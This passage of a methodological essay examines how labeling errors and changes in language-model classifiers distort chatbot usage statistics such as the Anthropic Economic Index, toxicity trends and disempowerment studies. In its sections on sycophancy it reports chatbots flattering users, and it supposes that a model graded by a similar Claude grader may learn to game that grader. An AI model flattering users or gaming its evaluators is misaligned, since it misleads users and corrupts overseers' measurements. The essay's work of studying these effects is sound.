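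False positives could produce such a ratio. Clio writes its summaries in English, and the Japanese word *kaigo* covers care for both elderly and disabled people. If the model always translated it as "elderly care", Clio would put a conversation about a disabled child in the group. If the true rate were 0.1% in both English and Japanese and the TPR were 80%, an FPR of 0.02% in English and 0.12% in Japanese would give measured rates of 0.1% and 0.2%. The test on invented conversations couldn't have detected this, because 1,300 conversations per language are too few to measure an FPR that low.

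Missed cases could also create a false difference between languages. English-speaking users' questions about aging parents might be spread over groups about dementia, insurance and family conflict, while similar summaries of Japanese conversations land in one group. If elder care were equally common in both languages, and that group captured 80% of the Japanese conversations about it but 40% of the English ones, the measured rate would be twice as high in Japanese, even with no false positives. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that other, similar groups may have a different mix of languages.

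Staff who are allowed to read conversations and are fluent in the languages could check for false positives by reading 100 conversations per language. In the example, only 40% of the Japanese conversations in the group would really be about elder care, compared with 80% of the English ones, and a sample of that size would be enough to detect the difference. Anthropic's general review found only about 3% of conversations out of place in the average group, so an error rate as high as the one in the example is unlikely unless the reviewers relied on English summaries that already contained the mistake.

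Ruling out missed cases takes more work. Researchers could ask one fixed question about every full transcript, such as whether the user wants help caring for an older person, and compare the rates by language. They could also have bilingual people translate a few hundred English conversations about aging, disability and family into Japanese and Chinese, then run both versions through Clio. If Clio puts a translation in a different group from the original, the ratio partly reflects how Clio handles each language.

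The Japanese finding is easy to believe without these checks, since nearly three in ten people in Japan are 65 or older. China has a smaller share of people that age than the United States, so the Chinese finding depends more on accurate labels. The group's title also covers research on aging populations, so some of its conversations may come from students writing essays on demographics rather than families looking for help.

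## What happens when the classifier or its prompt changes

Error rates can differ between months, just as they can between languages. Suppose that 0.5% of conversations involve a housing dispute every month, and that the classifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.1%. The measured rate is 0.90 × 0.5% + 0.1% × 99.5%, or about 0.55%. Then the company switches to a newer model with the same TPR but an FPR of 0.3%, and the measured rate rises to about 0.75%. A chart would show housing disputes becoming over a third more common, even though their true rate has not changed.

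Confidence intervals don't reveal this kind of change, called label drift. With a million conversations a month, random sampling moves each of these rates by only about 0.015 percentage points either way, so the false rise would look certain. Smaller drifts matter too. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest's daily measurements can detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in a policy's violation rate. For a rate measured at 0.55%, a rise in FPR from 0.10% to 0.13% would produce a change of that size.

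### What else moves a measured rate

Language models pick their words partly at random, so a classifier can label the same conversation differently on two runs. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 judge whether news comments were toxic, then relabeled about 61,000 of them in a later batch. The label changed for 2.4% of them (kappa = 0.93). If each of these roughly 1,460 comments was as likely to gain the label as to lose it, the measured rate would normally move by no more than about 0.13 percentage points, which is small compared with the 22% of comments that Haiku labels as toxic. Random variation mostly cancels out in a total, while label drift pushes the total in one direction. Researchers can separate the two by running the old classifier twice and the new one once on the same conversations.

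Real changes in what users do often follow events unrelated to the classifier. Anthropic found that tax-related conversations were eight times as common on April 14, 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. They dropped sharply on April 16. A new classifier could change how many conversations are labeled as tax-related, but it wouldn't cause a rise just before the deadline and a drop just after it.

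Anthropic (2026) reported in March that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026. According to a footnote, the drop was 12 points in countries where most students were on break and 5 points where school was in session. Holidays explain the difference between the two groups of countries, but not the 5-point drop where school was in session. The company's Super Bowl advertisements came out during the sample week and brought in many new users, which could explain that drop. A change in the classifier could also explain it.

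Upgrading the chatbot can also change the conversations themselves. If a new version gets the tenant's letter right the first time, she has no reason to ask for revisions, and a conversation that would have counted as collaboration now counts as delegation. The label is correct and the true rate of collaboration has fallen, even though she wants the same thing from the chatbot as before.

### The same texts with other models and prompts

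When different models label the same texts, changes in users or chatbots can't explain the differences between their labels. In *Beyond frequency measures* (2026), three models from different developers judged whether scientific terms had changed their meaning. On average, pairs of models agreed on 59% of the terms from astrophysics and 66% of those from a second field. The task is hard, and the human experts agreed with one another no more often than with the models. A company that switched to another developer's model could see differences of this size in its labels. Successive versions of one model will probably agree more often.

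Yue's news comments show how far the totals can move. The classifiers in this table answered the same question as the human raters, with the same definitions:

| Labeler | Share of comments labeled toxic |
|---|---|
| Human raters (at least half of a comment's raters) | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, on a 5% sample | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% |

Haiku also reversed a conclusion by rating comments deep in a thread as more toxic than those near the top, whereas human raters found them slightly less toxic. When Yue added the comment that each reply was answering to the prompt, the false rise in toxicity among replies became about a quarter larger.

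Researchers may not know that their classifier has changed. *OLAF* (2025) warns that a provider can update a model without changing its name, and that small changes in the prompt's wording or in the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words, can alter the results. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* recommends recording the model version and the full prompt, which helps with announced upgrades but not with unannounced ones. Unannounced changes are mostly a problem for academics who rent access to a model, because a company that studies its own chatbot decides when its models change.

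### Editions of the Anthropic Economic Index

Anthropic's Economic Index is the best-documented case of a usage study that changed its classifier. Since the first edition in February 2025, Anthropic has sorted Claude conversations into "automation", in which users hand over a task, and the more collaborative "augmentation". Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 to label conversations for the September 2025 edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, whereas the March edition had used Sonnet 3.7. Because the change complicated comparisons, they also labeled the September edition's data, which came from August, with Sonnet 3.7.

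| Conversations from | Labeling model | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | As in the first edition | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | Sonnet 4 | 49% | 47% |
| August 2025, relabeled | Sonnet 3.7 | 45% | Not reported |
| November 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 52% |

The relabeling cuts the rise in automation since January from 8 points to 4. It also undermines a headline finding of the September edition, that automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time. With automation at 45%, augmentation would be ahead unless Sonnet 3.7 had labeled more than 10% of conversations as neither, and Sonnet 4 labeled only about 4% that way. Readers could learn this only from a footnote.

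The rise in automation probably happened, since both models measured one. Appel and colleagues found it across a wide range of occupations, which rules out a shift toward occupations where people delegate more as the cause. This does little to rule out label drift, because a new classifier that leans toward "automation" would do so in every occupation.

The trend reversed in the next edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* for January. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) found that automation had fallen 4 points to 45% and that augmentation was again more common. They suggest that new features such as file creation and memory may have made use more collaborative. But the labeling model had also changed again, to Sonnet 4.5. They note in a footnote that different models can give different classifications and that these effects "tend to be modest". The only such effect the Index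 had quantified was the gap between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, which was also 4 points. The footnote gives no figure from relabeling the same conversations with Sonnet 4.5 and the earlier model, so the fall could reflect either the new features or the change of model.

The share of "directive" conversations, one of the two kinds of automation, fell 7 points, from 39% to 32%. Automation as a whole fell by only 4 points, so the other kind, the "feedback loop", in which the user hands over a task but reports back on how it is going, must have grown by about 3. The two kinds are similar, and a new classifier could easily divide them differently.

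Later editions changed more than the labeling model. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic switched from the 2010 to the 2019 version of the occupational codes that sort tasks into job groups. Under the new codes, computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February. Anthropic also reported that this group's share had fallen by 18% since August, when it was about 37%. An 18% decrease would have left about 30%, so Anthropic probably used different codes for the 35% and 18% figures.

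The June 2026 edition, the latest so far, replaced seven-day samples with continuous sampling and combined ordinary chats with sessions in Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks. Neither the March nor the June edition names the labeling model in its main text. Anthropic expects that classifying Claude's work accurately will remain "a moving target", partly because AI systems may increasingly interact with each other in ways that simple classifiers can't capture.

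### One classifier for the whole period

For their 2025 study of ChatGPT, OpenAI's economists used GPT-5 to label messages going back to mid-2024. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so they must have labeled the messages retrospectively, apparently with one model for the whole period. The study found that over a year, Writing fell from 34% to 24% of messages and Technical Help from nearly 12% to 5%. A change of classifier can't explain these falls, although GPT-5 may make more mistakes on messages from some months than from others.

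OpenAI's monthly figures don't automatically share this advantage. The prompts are the same, but running them on a new model creates a new classifier. To keep the series comparable, OpenAI would have to keep using the same model, or relabel earlier months and publish revised figures each time it upgrades, as statistical offices do with economic data.

### When the chatbot and its judge change together

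Usage studies also measure how the chatbot behaves, and companies often use their own models as judges. If a company upgrades the chatbot and the judge at once, the change in the judge's errors can hide or exaggerate the change in the chatbot's behavior. Suppose an old chatbot flatters users in 10% of conversations and its successor does so in 5%. The old judge has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 3%, while the new judge has rates of 95% and 6%. The measured rate of flattery would fall only from 10.7% to about 10.5%, even though the true rate halved.

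| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old chatbot (true rate 10%) | 10.7% | 14.9% |
| New chatbot (true rate 5%) | 6.9% | 10.5% |

A company that always uses its latest judge would compare 10.7% with 10.5% and conclude that the upgrade had achieved almost nothing. Using either judge for both measurements would have shown a clear improvement. With a more lenient new judge, the same mistake could make an upgrade look like an improvement when it wasn't.

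Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (April 2026) mostly avoided this problem. The researchers sampled a million Claude.ai conversations, kept about 639,000 from different users, and found roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A classifier found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9% of these conversations and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic used these findings to write training conversations for its next models, and reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance.

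The comparison of the two models comes from a stress test, not from ordinary traffic. Anthropic took conversations with sycophantic replies from earlier models, which users had shared through the feedback button. It gave part of each conversation to the new model, which read the earlier replies as its own, and graded what the model wrote next. Models tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies, so this makes it harder for them to change course. In discussing the study's limitations, Anthropic names Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its automated grader. It mentions no other grader for the stress test, so this older model probably judged both Opus versions.

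With a fixed judge, false positives would make the improvement look too small. If the judge had a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, a measured fall from 30% to 15% would mean the true rate had fallen by more than half, from about 33% to 13%. But two other features of the test could make the improvement look too large.

If Anthropic chose many of the conversations from Opus 4.6, the test would consist of situations in which that model is known to fail, and a different model could do better on them without being less sycophantic overall. The training could also affect the result, because another instance of Claude graded the new model's answers against the principles Anthropic has written for Claude. If Sonnet 4.5 grades in a similar way, Opus 4.7 may have learned to write answers that a Claude grader rates as frank. Having people grade a sample of both models' answers,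 without knowing which model wrote which, would address this second problem. Anthropic verified some grades by hand, but describes them only as a small subset.

The stress test can't measure how often Opus 4.7 flatters people in ordinary use. To find out, Anthropic would have to repeat the original study on new conversations. The 25% figure for relationships would be a fair baseline only if Sonnet 4.5 also graded those conversations.

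### The end of Perspective

Sometimes a classifier is shut down. For years, researchers mostly used Google's Perspective API to measure toxic language online. According to Yue, Perspective stopped accepting new users in February 2026 and will shut down at the end of the year. Language models will probably replace it.

Switching from human raters to a language model partway through a series could produce a large jump in measured toxicity, since the Claude models labeled about three times as many news comments toxic as people did. Adjusting the model's cutoff to match the human total may not remove the disagreement. Yue had Haiku rate comments from 0 to 100 and labeled only as many toxic as the human raters had, but Haiku's labels still showed toxicity rising with depth in a thread, while the human labels showed it falling.

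Much of the problem is that Haiku tends to mistake the word "you" for hostility, and replies deep in a thread address someone more often. It wrongly labeled as toxic 12% of the harmless comments without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. It made the same mistake on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, but not in the one collection of chatbot dialogues that Yue tested. That is encouraging for studies of chatbots, where nearly every message addresses the other party.

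Yue couldn't include Perspective in the comparison because it no longer accepted new users. Yue used Detoxify instead, a classifier trained on data from Perspective's maker. Researchers who still have access can score old and new texts with Perspective until the end of December, after which they will have only the scores they saved.

### Keeping a series comparable

Researchers can freeze the classifier, let the old and new classifiers overlap, relabel old conversations, or test every new version on the same examples. Companies retire models and delete conversations, and each remedy depends on one or both:

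| Remedy | Once the old model is gone | Once the conversations are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model version | Ends, unless the researchers have their own copy of the model | Still works for new months, but nobody can check the old labels |
| Overlap period | Impossible, so it has to come first | Little affected, because it needs conversations only briefly |
| Relabeled archive | Still works, because the new model does the labeling | Covers only what is left |
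| Fixed test set | Still works if the researchers saved the old model's answers | Shrinks if it contains users' private conversations |

The simplest option is to freeze the classifier, as Dobi and colleagues do where their providers allow it. Researchers can freeze a model with downloadable weights permanently, but its labels can still change with how they run it. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) includes a sample log in which a model update lowers agreement with human labels from a kappa of 0.61 to 0.58, and a change in numerical precision (how finely the computer rounds its calculations) lowers it to 0.53. A frozen classifier also keeps its old mistakes, and may do badly on kinds of use that didn't exist when its developers trained it.

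In an overlap period, both classifiers label the same conversations without anyone having to read them, and the study publishes both rates. In the example of housing disputes, the new classifier would apply the label about 20 more times in an overlap of 10,000 conversations, which is barely enough to notice, and about 200 more times in 100,000. Appel and colleagues did something similar when they relabeled the August data. Pinterest applies the idea to the risk scores that guide its sampling. When the model that produces the scores changes, Dobi and colleagues compute the violation rate with both the old and the new scores and check that the results agree.

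How to join the two series depends on why the classifiers' results differ. In the overlap, the old classifier measures 0.55% and the new one 0.75%, so researchers could subtract 0.2 percentage points from later figures or divide them by 1.36. Suppose the true rate then doubles to 1%, and the new classifier measures 1.2%. The old classifier would have measured 1.0%. Subtracting gives that figure, while dividing gives 0.88%. Subtracting works here because only the false positive rate changed. If the new classifier had found more of the real disputes, dividing would come closer. To learn which correction applies, researchers have to read a sample of the conversations on which the classifiers disagree.

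Relabeling an archive applies one classifier to the whole period, as in OpenAI's study. Dobi and colleagues do this periodically when policies and prompts change, but they keep their samples and labels only for a limited time. Users also delete conversations, probably not at random. Suppose the old classifier labeled 550 of 100,000 conversations as housing disputes, and a year later users have deleted 30% of all conversations but half of the labeled ones. The old labels on the remaining 70,000 give a rate of 0.39%. If a new classifier measures 0.45% on them, the rate seems to have fallen from 0.55%, even though the new classifier labels more of the remaining conversations than the old one did. Researchers can avoid this error by saving the old labels and comparing the two classifiers only on conversations that still exist.

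A fixed test set consists of human-labeled conversations that every new classifier also has to label. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends repeating such checks continually, since providers may retire or update models without notice. At Pinterest, models differ by more than ten percentage points in the share of real violations they find, so Dobi and colleagues insist on a new test with every model update. Unlike an overlap, a test set shows which classifier is closer to the human labels. But for rare properties it is usually too small to distinguish a false positive rate of 0.1% from one of 0.3%.

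Researchers who track only kappa can miss drift, even with a large test set. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test conversations are housing disputes. The old classifier misses 20 and wrongly labels 20 others, while the new one misses 10 and wrongly labels 30. Kappa rises slightly, from 0.78 to 0.80, so a check based on kappa would accept the new classifier. But the share of these same conversations labeled as housing disputes rises from 10% to 12%.

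## How labeling errors distort comparisons and trends

Much of what usage studies report is a difference, such as a rise from one year to the next or a gap between two kinds of conversation. A difference can be more trustworthy than the rates behind it, because an error that affects both rates equally partly cancels out. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true rates in two periods. If the classifier's TPR and FPR stay the same, the difference shrinks just as a gap between two languages does:

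measured difference = (TPR − FPR) × (p₂ − p₁)

Equal errors can't create a difference, and they can't reverse one unless the classifier is worse than chance.

### The rise in non-work messages

Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work grew from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. If their classifier recognizes 90% of non-work messages and wrongly labels 10% of work messages as non-work, the true share grew from about 54% to 79%. The measured rise of 20 points is then only 80% of the true rise of 25 points.

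These error rates are invented but realistic. If half of the test messages are about work, and false positives and false negatives are equally common, kappa equals TPR − FPR. Secondary accounts give a kappa of 0.83 for this classifier, which would then imply a true rise of about 24 points.

The shrinkage also affects growth figures. Total messages grew almost sixfold over the year, and according to the labels, work messages grew 3.4-fold and other messages eightfold. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, work messages actually grew only about 2.7-fold. An economist who relied on the 3.4-fold figure would overestimate how quickly people adopted ChatGPT for their jobs.

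All this assumes that the classifier's error rates stayed the same. GPT-5 apparently labeled messages from the whole period, but the messages themselves changed. The similar classifier that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella tested mostly erred by labeling personal questions in professional language as work. If people wrote that way more often in 2024, OpenAI's classifier would have missed more personal messages then, and part of the apparent rise in personal use would come from the change in errors. If it caught 85% of personal messages in 2024 and 90% in 2025, the true rise would be about 21 points instead of 25.

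Labeling errors could hardly have produced the whole rise in the share of non-work messages. To do so, the classifier would have had to label more than a quarter of personal messages as work in 2024 and none in 2025. More than two thirds of the growth in non-work use came from people who had already signed up, so new users who write differently can't account for most of it. OpenAI's *2026q1 update* (2026) reports that the balance between work and other use on consumer accounts continued to follow past trends in early 2026.

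False positives can distort relative changes even when they mostly cancel out of differences in percentage points. If a rare property doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% of conversations, a classifier with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% will measure a rise from 1.09% to 1.18%. The difference in percentage points is nearly right, but the measured relative increase is 8% instead of 100%.

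### When the errors change too

If the error rates differ between the two periods, the measured difference has two further parts:

measured difference = (TPR₁ − FPR₁) × (p₂ − p₁) + (TPR₂ − TPR₁) × p₂ + (FPR₂ − FPR₁) × (1 − p₂)

Suppose housing disputes fall from 10% to 8% of conversations during a year in which many more people start planning vacations with a chatbot. The classifier finds 80% of real disputes all year, but it mistakes some complaints about vacation apartments for housing disputes, so its false positive rate rises from 5% to 9%.

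| Part of the measured difference | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Real fall of 2 points, shrunk by 0.80 − 0.05 | −1.5 points |
| Change in TPR | 0 |
| Change in FPR, 4 points × 0.92 | +3.7 points |
| Measured change, from 12.5% to 14.7% | +2.2 points |

A report would announce a rise in housing disputes in a year when they became less common.

For a rare property, p₂ is close to zero, so a change in the FPR shifts the measured trend by almost the same amount, while a change in the TPR has little effect.

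### Labels as outcomes and labels as explanatory variables

Researchers often estimate such differences with a regression, which calculates how much an outcome changes on average as an explanatory variable changes. When they estimate a trend, the month is the explanatory variable and the label is the outcome. If they ask whether conversations about housing disputes are longer than others, the label is the explanatory variable and the length is the outcome.

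Errors in the outcome can distort a comparison when they vary with the explanatory variable. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on replacing study participants with language models, gives an example. A model predicts a number, such as the amount people donate, for two equally large political groups. Its predictions are too high by δ/2 for one group and too low by δ/2 for the other, so its errors average zero but the estimated gap between the groups is off by δ. The condition in *Benchmark Illusion* that errors be equal across groups also applies to variables that don't divide people into groups, such as the length of a patient's hospital stay.

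When a study uses the label as its explanatory variable, labeling errors put some conversations in the wrong comparison group. In the table of 1,000 conversations at the start, 80 of the 125 that the classifier labeled as housing disputes really were disputes (64%), as were 20 of the 875 unlabeled ones (2.3%). If real disputes average 20 messages and other conversations average 8, the labeled group will average 15.7 messages and the unlabeled group 8.3. The true gap of 12 messages is multiplied by about 0.62 (0.64 − 0.023) and appears as 7.4. If the label were the outcome instead, the factor would be 0.75.

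Unlike TPR − FPR, this factor shrinks toward zero when the property is rare. With the same classifier and a true rate of 1%, only 14% of the conversations labeled as housing disputes would actually be housing disputes, and the measured gap would be about 1.6 messages instead of 12. Yet about 95% of all labels would be correct. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that later analysis can be biased even when labeling accuracy is above 90%.

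Errors in numeric scores can also distort estimated relationships. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* gives an example in which students with more specific goals perform better. Random error in the goal scores flattened the estimated slope, while systematic error left it at 0.49, close to the true 0.50.

Missed cases can distort a comparison further if they aren't a random selection. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) used a small language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, to see whether remote jobs pay more. Based on the model's labels, remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more than comparable on-site jobs. After correction, the estimate was about 15%.

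Nearly all the postings that the model labeled as remote were remote, so the usual check of reading a sample of them would have turned up few errors. But the model missed 55% of the remote postings, and these paid roughly 8% more than similar ones that it found. It caught short postings with the word "remote" near the top and missed long ones that used the word only once, and long postings tend to be for better-paid jobs. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but picked them at random, two thirds of the bias disappeared. More data would not have removed the bias. In 200 resampled datasets of the same size, the 95% confidence interval from the model's labels never contained the corrected value.

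A chatbot study could easily put users in the wrong comparison group. If its loneliness classifier detected only users who say they are lonely in their first message, the study would count more reticent lonely users as not lonely.

### How "you" created a false trend

Yue's study of toxic comments is the clearest demonstration of a false trend, and it also shows how far models differ in their totals. The study used 1.25 million comments from news sites, in about 271,000 reply threads. Several crowd raters labeled each comment. A comment that starts a thread has depth 0, a reply to it has depth 1, and so on.

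According to the human labels, toxicity falls slightly with reply depth, by 0.12 percentage points per level. According to Claude Haiku 5.5's labels, it rises by 0.93 points per level. By the fifth level of replies, this amounts to a decrease of 0.6 points in the human labels and an increase of 4.7 points in Haiku's. Haiku's labels therefore support the common belief that online arguments escalate, while the human labels suggest the opposite.

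Behind this is Haiku's tendency to mistake "you" and related words for hostility. It labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Among comments that the human majority called non-toxic, a single human rater was far less sensitive to such words:

| Second-person words in a non-toxic comment | Haiku labels it toxic | A single human rater labels it toxic |
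|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 6% |
| Four or more | 51% | 10% |

Second-person words appear in 23% of non-toxic comments that start a thread and 61% of those six or more levels down, so Haiku's false positives increase with depth.

Yue tested whether the words themselves cause the errors by rewriting 24,116 comments with a fixed rule, which changed "you" to "they" or "them", "your" to "their" and so on, and having Haiku label them again. The false rise, measured as the gap between Haiku's slope and the human one, fell by two thirds, from 1.23 to 0.40 points per level, and disappeared entirely in comparisons within single threads.

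Two results count against the possibility that Haiku detected subtle hostility that the raters missed because they saw each comment alone. For about 9,900 replies, other raters also saw the comment being answered, and toxicity still fell with depth in their labels. Among comments in which no rater found anything wrong, Haiku's false-positive rate rose from 8% to 43% as the number of second-person words increased.

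#### Splitting the error into parts

Yue's central result generalizes the formula for two periods to any trend across comments. Let Zᵢ be the human label of comment i (1 for toxic, 0 for non-toxic) and Yᵢ the model's label. A slope is a weighted sum of labels, L(Z) = Σ wᵢZᵢ, in which deep comments have positive weights, shallow ones have negative weights, and the weights add up to zero. The model's slope L(Y) then differs from the human one by exactly

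L(Y) − L(Z) = (TPR − FPR − 1) × L(Z) + S_FP + S_TP

Here S_FP is the sum of wᵢ(Yᵢ − FPR) over the non-toxic comments, and S_TP is the sum of wᵢ(Yᵢ − TPR) over the toxic ones. In words, the distortion consists of ordinary shrinkage, a part from false positives that become more or less frequent with depth, and a part from true positives that do. If errors ignore a comment's place in the thread, S_FP and S_TP are zero on average and only the shrinkage remains. Yue calls errors that follow the place "structured", and only they can create or reverse a trend. Haiku's slope breaks down roughly like this:

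| Part | Points per level |
|---|---|
| Slope of the human labels | −0.12 |
| Shrinkage | +0.06 |
| Structured false positives | +0.95 |
| Structured true positives | +0.04 |
| Slope of Haiku's labels | +0.93 |

Among comments that people call non-toxic, the true rate of toxicity is zero at every depth, so any trend with depth in a model's labels comes from errors. On these comments, the share Haiku labeled toxic rose by 1.02 points per level of depth, compared with 0.01 for a single human rater.

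#### Why agreement did not reveal it

A small pattern in a labeler's errors can create a false trend. In Yue's example, 10% of comments are toxic at every depth from 0 to 6, so there is no real trend. A labeler finds 80% of the toxic comments, and its false positive rate is 5% at depth 0 and rises by one percentage point per level. The measured toxicity rate therefore climbs from 12.5% to 17.9%, or 0.9 points per level. The labeler's kappa is 0.58, which many researchers would accept.

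Higher agreement with human raters doesn't guarantee an accurate slope either. Yue proves that a labeler that has a kappa of 0.9 and flags as many of the news comments as people do could produce any slope from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level, depending on where its few mistakes fall. Labelers with higher kappas usually distorted the slope less, but this didn't hold among the models a study would be choosing between. With cutoffs adjusted to match the human total, Haiku agreed with the raters better than Google's Gemma did (kappas of 0.31 and 0.26), but its slope was still positive, at +0.23. Gemma's slope was −0.22, closer to the raters' −0.16 on the same comments.

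Better prompts didn't reduce the distortion. Adding eight human-labeled examples raised Haiku's kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but made the false rise larger, as did telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic. Letting it reason at length before answering increased the distortion from 1.24 to 2.07 points per level. Larger samples made wrong conclusions more common. Yue compared the conclusions drawn from Haiku's labels and from human labels (a significant rise, a significant fall or neither). The conclusions differed in 70% of samples of 10,000 comments and in all samples of 100,000.

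The standard Rogan-Gladen correction did not work either. Applied to a slope, it divides by TPR − FPR, which was about 0.46 for Haiku. This undoes the shrinkage but also more than doubles the part of the slope created by structured errors. The correction moved Haiku's slope from +0.93 to +2.02, further from the human slope of −0.12. Across all the labelers, corpora and patterns that Yue examined, it moved the estimate away from the human one in 56% of the cases where it could be calculated. Yue therefore recommends estimating the trend directly from a targeted sample of human labels.

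#### The exception for chatbot dialogues

Yue tested Haiku on 5,784 dialogues between people and chatbots and found no bias against "you". Such a bias probably wouldn't have created a trend in these dialogues anyway, since people and chatbots address each other about as often at the start as later on.

Haiku still underestimated the trend. The share of unsafe turns rose by 1.02 points with each turn according to the human labels, but by 0.52 according to Haiku's. These dialogues come from a dataset in which people deliberately provoked chatbots, so ordinary conversations might give different results. Other features of a text may cause the same problem as "you" did in the news comments if they mislead the classifier and become more common over the range being compared. Length and emotional language are obvious candidates in chatbot conversations.

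### Did disempowerment potential become more common?

Sharma and colleagues studied change over time using feedback conversations, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary ones. They sampled more than 500,000 from late 2024 to late 2025 and rated them with the same models and prompts as in the main study. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

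One classifier rated every month, so label drift can't explain the rise. If the classifier's error rates were constant, the true rise was larger than the measured one. But the conversations changed, and the error rates may have changed with them. For example, if the measured share had risen from 4% to 7%, an increase in the false positive rate from 1% to 4% could have produced nearly all of that rise.

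The false positive rate might have increased if conversations grew longer, because Opus would have had more chances in each one to come across a worrying phrase. It might also have increased if users uploaded more screenshots, because the researchers replaced all images with a placeholder. For example, a user might upload a screenshot of a partner's messages and ask whether they sound angry. Opus can't see the screenshot, so the assistant's careful reading of it looks like a confident guess about another person's feelings, which is one of the most common forms of reality distortion in the study.

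The effect of vulnerability is harder to separate from labeling error because Opus rated both vulnerability and disempowerment potential. Signs that users were vulnerable increased substantially over the same months, and vulnerable users' conversations had more disempowerment potential. But if Opus tends to give higher disempowerment ratings when users are distressed, even when the assistant responds well, the two ratings will rise together.

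Sharma and colleagues checked whether a shift in topics explained the rise. The six areas of life with the highest rates all became more common during the period, which would raise the overall rate by itself. But the rate also rose within these areas, so the shift in topics can't be the whole explanation. The check also accounts for classification errors that differ between topics, but not for errors that grow within a topic. Similarly, Haiku's false rise in toxicity persisted when Yue compared only comments from the same thread.

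The rise began around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 but unfolded over several months, so the researchers don't attribute it to the models alone. Users may have become more willing to reveal personal troubles, or different people may have started to give feedback. And as chatbots make fewer plain mistakes, users have less reason to submit complaints about them, which leaves personal conversations as a larger share of the feedback. In all these cases, the labels could be right and the trend in the sample real even if ordinary use had no similar trend.

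Anthropic's staff may read feedback conversations, so they could test whether the classifier's error rates changed over time. To have a good chance of distinguishing a false positive rate of 1% from one of 4%, they would need to read about 400 harmless conversations from each end of the period and compare how often the classifier had flagged them.

The study also looked for signs that users had already come to harm, for example by acting on a false belief. These signs became more common in the summer of 2025 and then declined. In ordinary traffic, their rate for reality distortion was 0.048%. At that rate, a month's sample of about 33,000 conversations would contain only about 16 cases. The feedback data may well contain more, but a handful of errors could still distort the trend.

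### Did users prefer these conversations?

In the same feedback data, conversations labeled as having moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The label is the explanatory variable here, and the outcome contains no labeling error because it comes from users' own clicks. If the classifier's mistakes were unrelated to whether users were pleased, they would only have narrowed the gap, and users' real preference would be stronger than measured.

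The classifier's mistakes may well depend on whether users liked the conversation, because the classifier reads their replies. Sharma and colleagues describe users who accept the assistant's scripts with replies such as "perfect" and "I'll send this". People who write "perfect" are also more likely to click thumbs up. If Opus treats such replies as signs that users are handing over decisions, it will wrongly flag some harmless conversations that went well. In the following invented example, users like harmful and harmless conversations equally. The classifier has a TPR of 80%, and it wrongly flags 4% of harmless conversations with a thumbs up and 1% of those with a thumbs down.

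| 10,000 feedback conversations | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Share with thumbs up |
|---|---|---|---|
| With disempowerment potential | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| Harmless | 5,700 | 3,800 | 60% |
| Correctly flagged | 240 | 160 | 60% |
| Wrongly flagged | 228 | 38 | 86% |
| All flagged | 468 | 198 | 70% |

The classifier is right about 96% of the conversations, yet it creates a ten-point preference that doesn't exist.

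Some of the association between severity and user approval may come from the definitions rather than from labeling errors. For value judgments, the severity scale depends on how much the user relies on the assistant's verdict. A user who objects to an overbearing answer relies on it less, so the conversation gets a lower severity rating and probably a thumbs down. Severity and approval would then be correlated even with a perfect classifier, because the severity rating partly measures whether the user goes along with the assistant.

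In one case in the study, this clearly happened in the opposite direction. When users had already acted on the assistant's advice against their own values, their conversations received far fewer thumbs up than average. Sharma and colleagues explain that the classifier recognizes these conversations partly by expressions of regret, so low ratings are to be expected. Users who had adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs up than average. The researchers take this as a hint that people may not notice when they adopt false beliefs. That seems reasonable, but contented agreement is also easier to spot as a sign of belief than silent doubt.

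The researchers report that the pattern held across all topics, so a mix of popular subjects doesn't explain it. They caution that a thumbs up applies to the whole conversation and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less disempowering answer. To separate preference from labeling error, people could label a sample of the conversations without seeing the user's replies to the advice or the final rating. Seeing the outcome may influence human readers too. In Farahat's study, the relationship between pay and one person's judgments of whether jobs were remote was about three times as steep when that person could see the salary as when it was hidden, although the difference was not conclusive.

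Another experiment in the disempowerment study doesn't depend on users' reactions. Companies train chatbots partly with preference models, which learn from human ratings to score answers. Sharma and colleagues collected 360 invented prompts that invite disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and used a preference model to select the highest-scoring ones. Selecting more strictly made little difference to the share of answers that Opus judged disempowering. This suggests that the preference model lacks the strong preference for disempowering answers that users' thumbs ratings seem to show.

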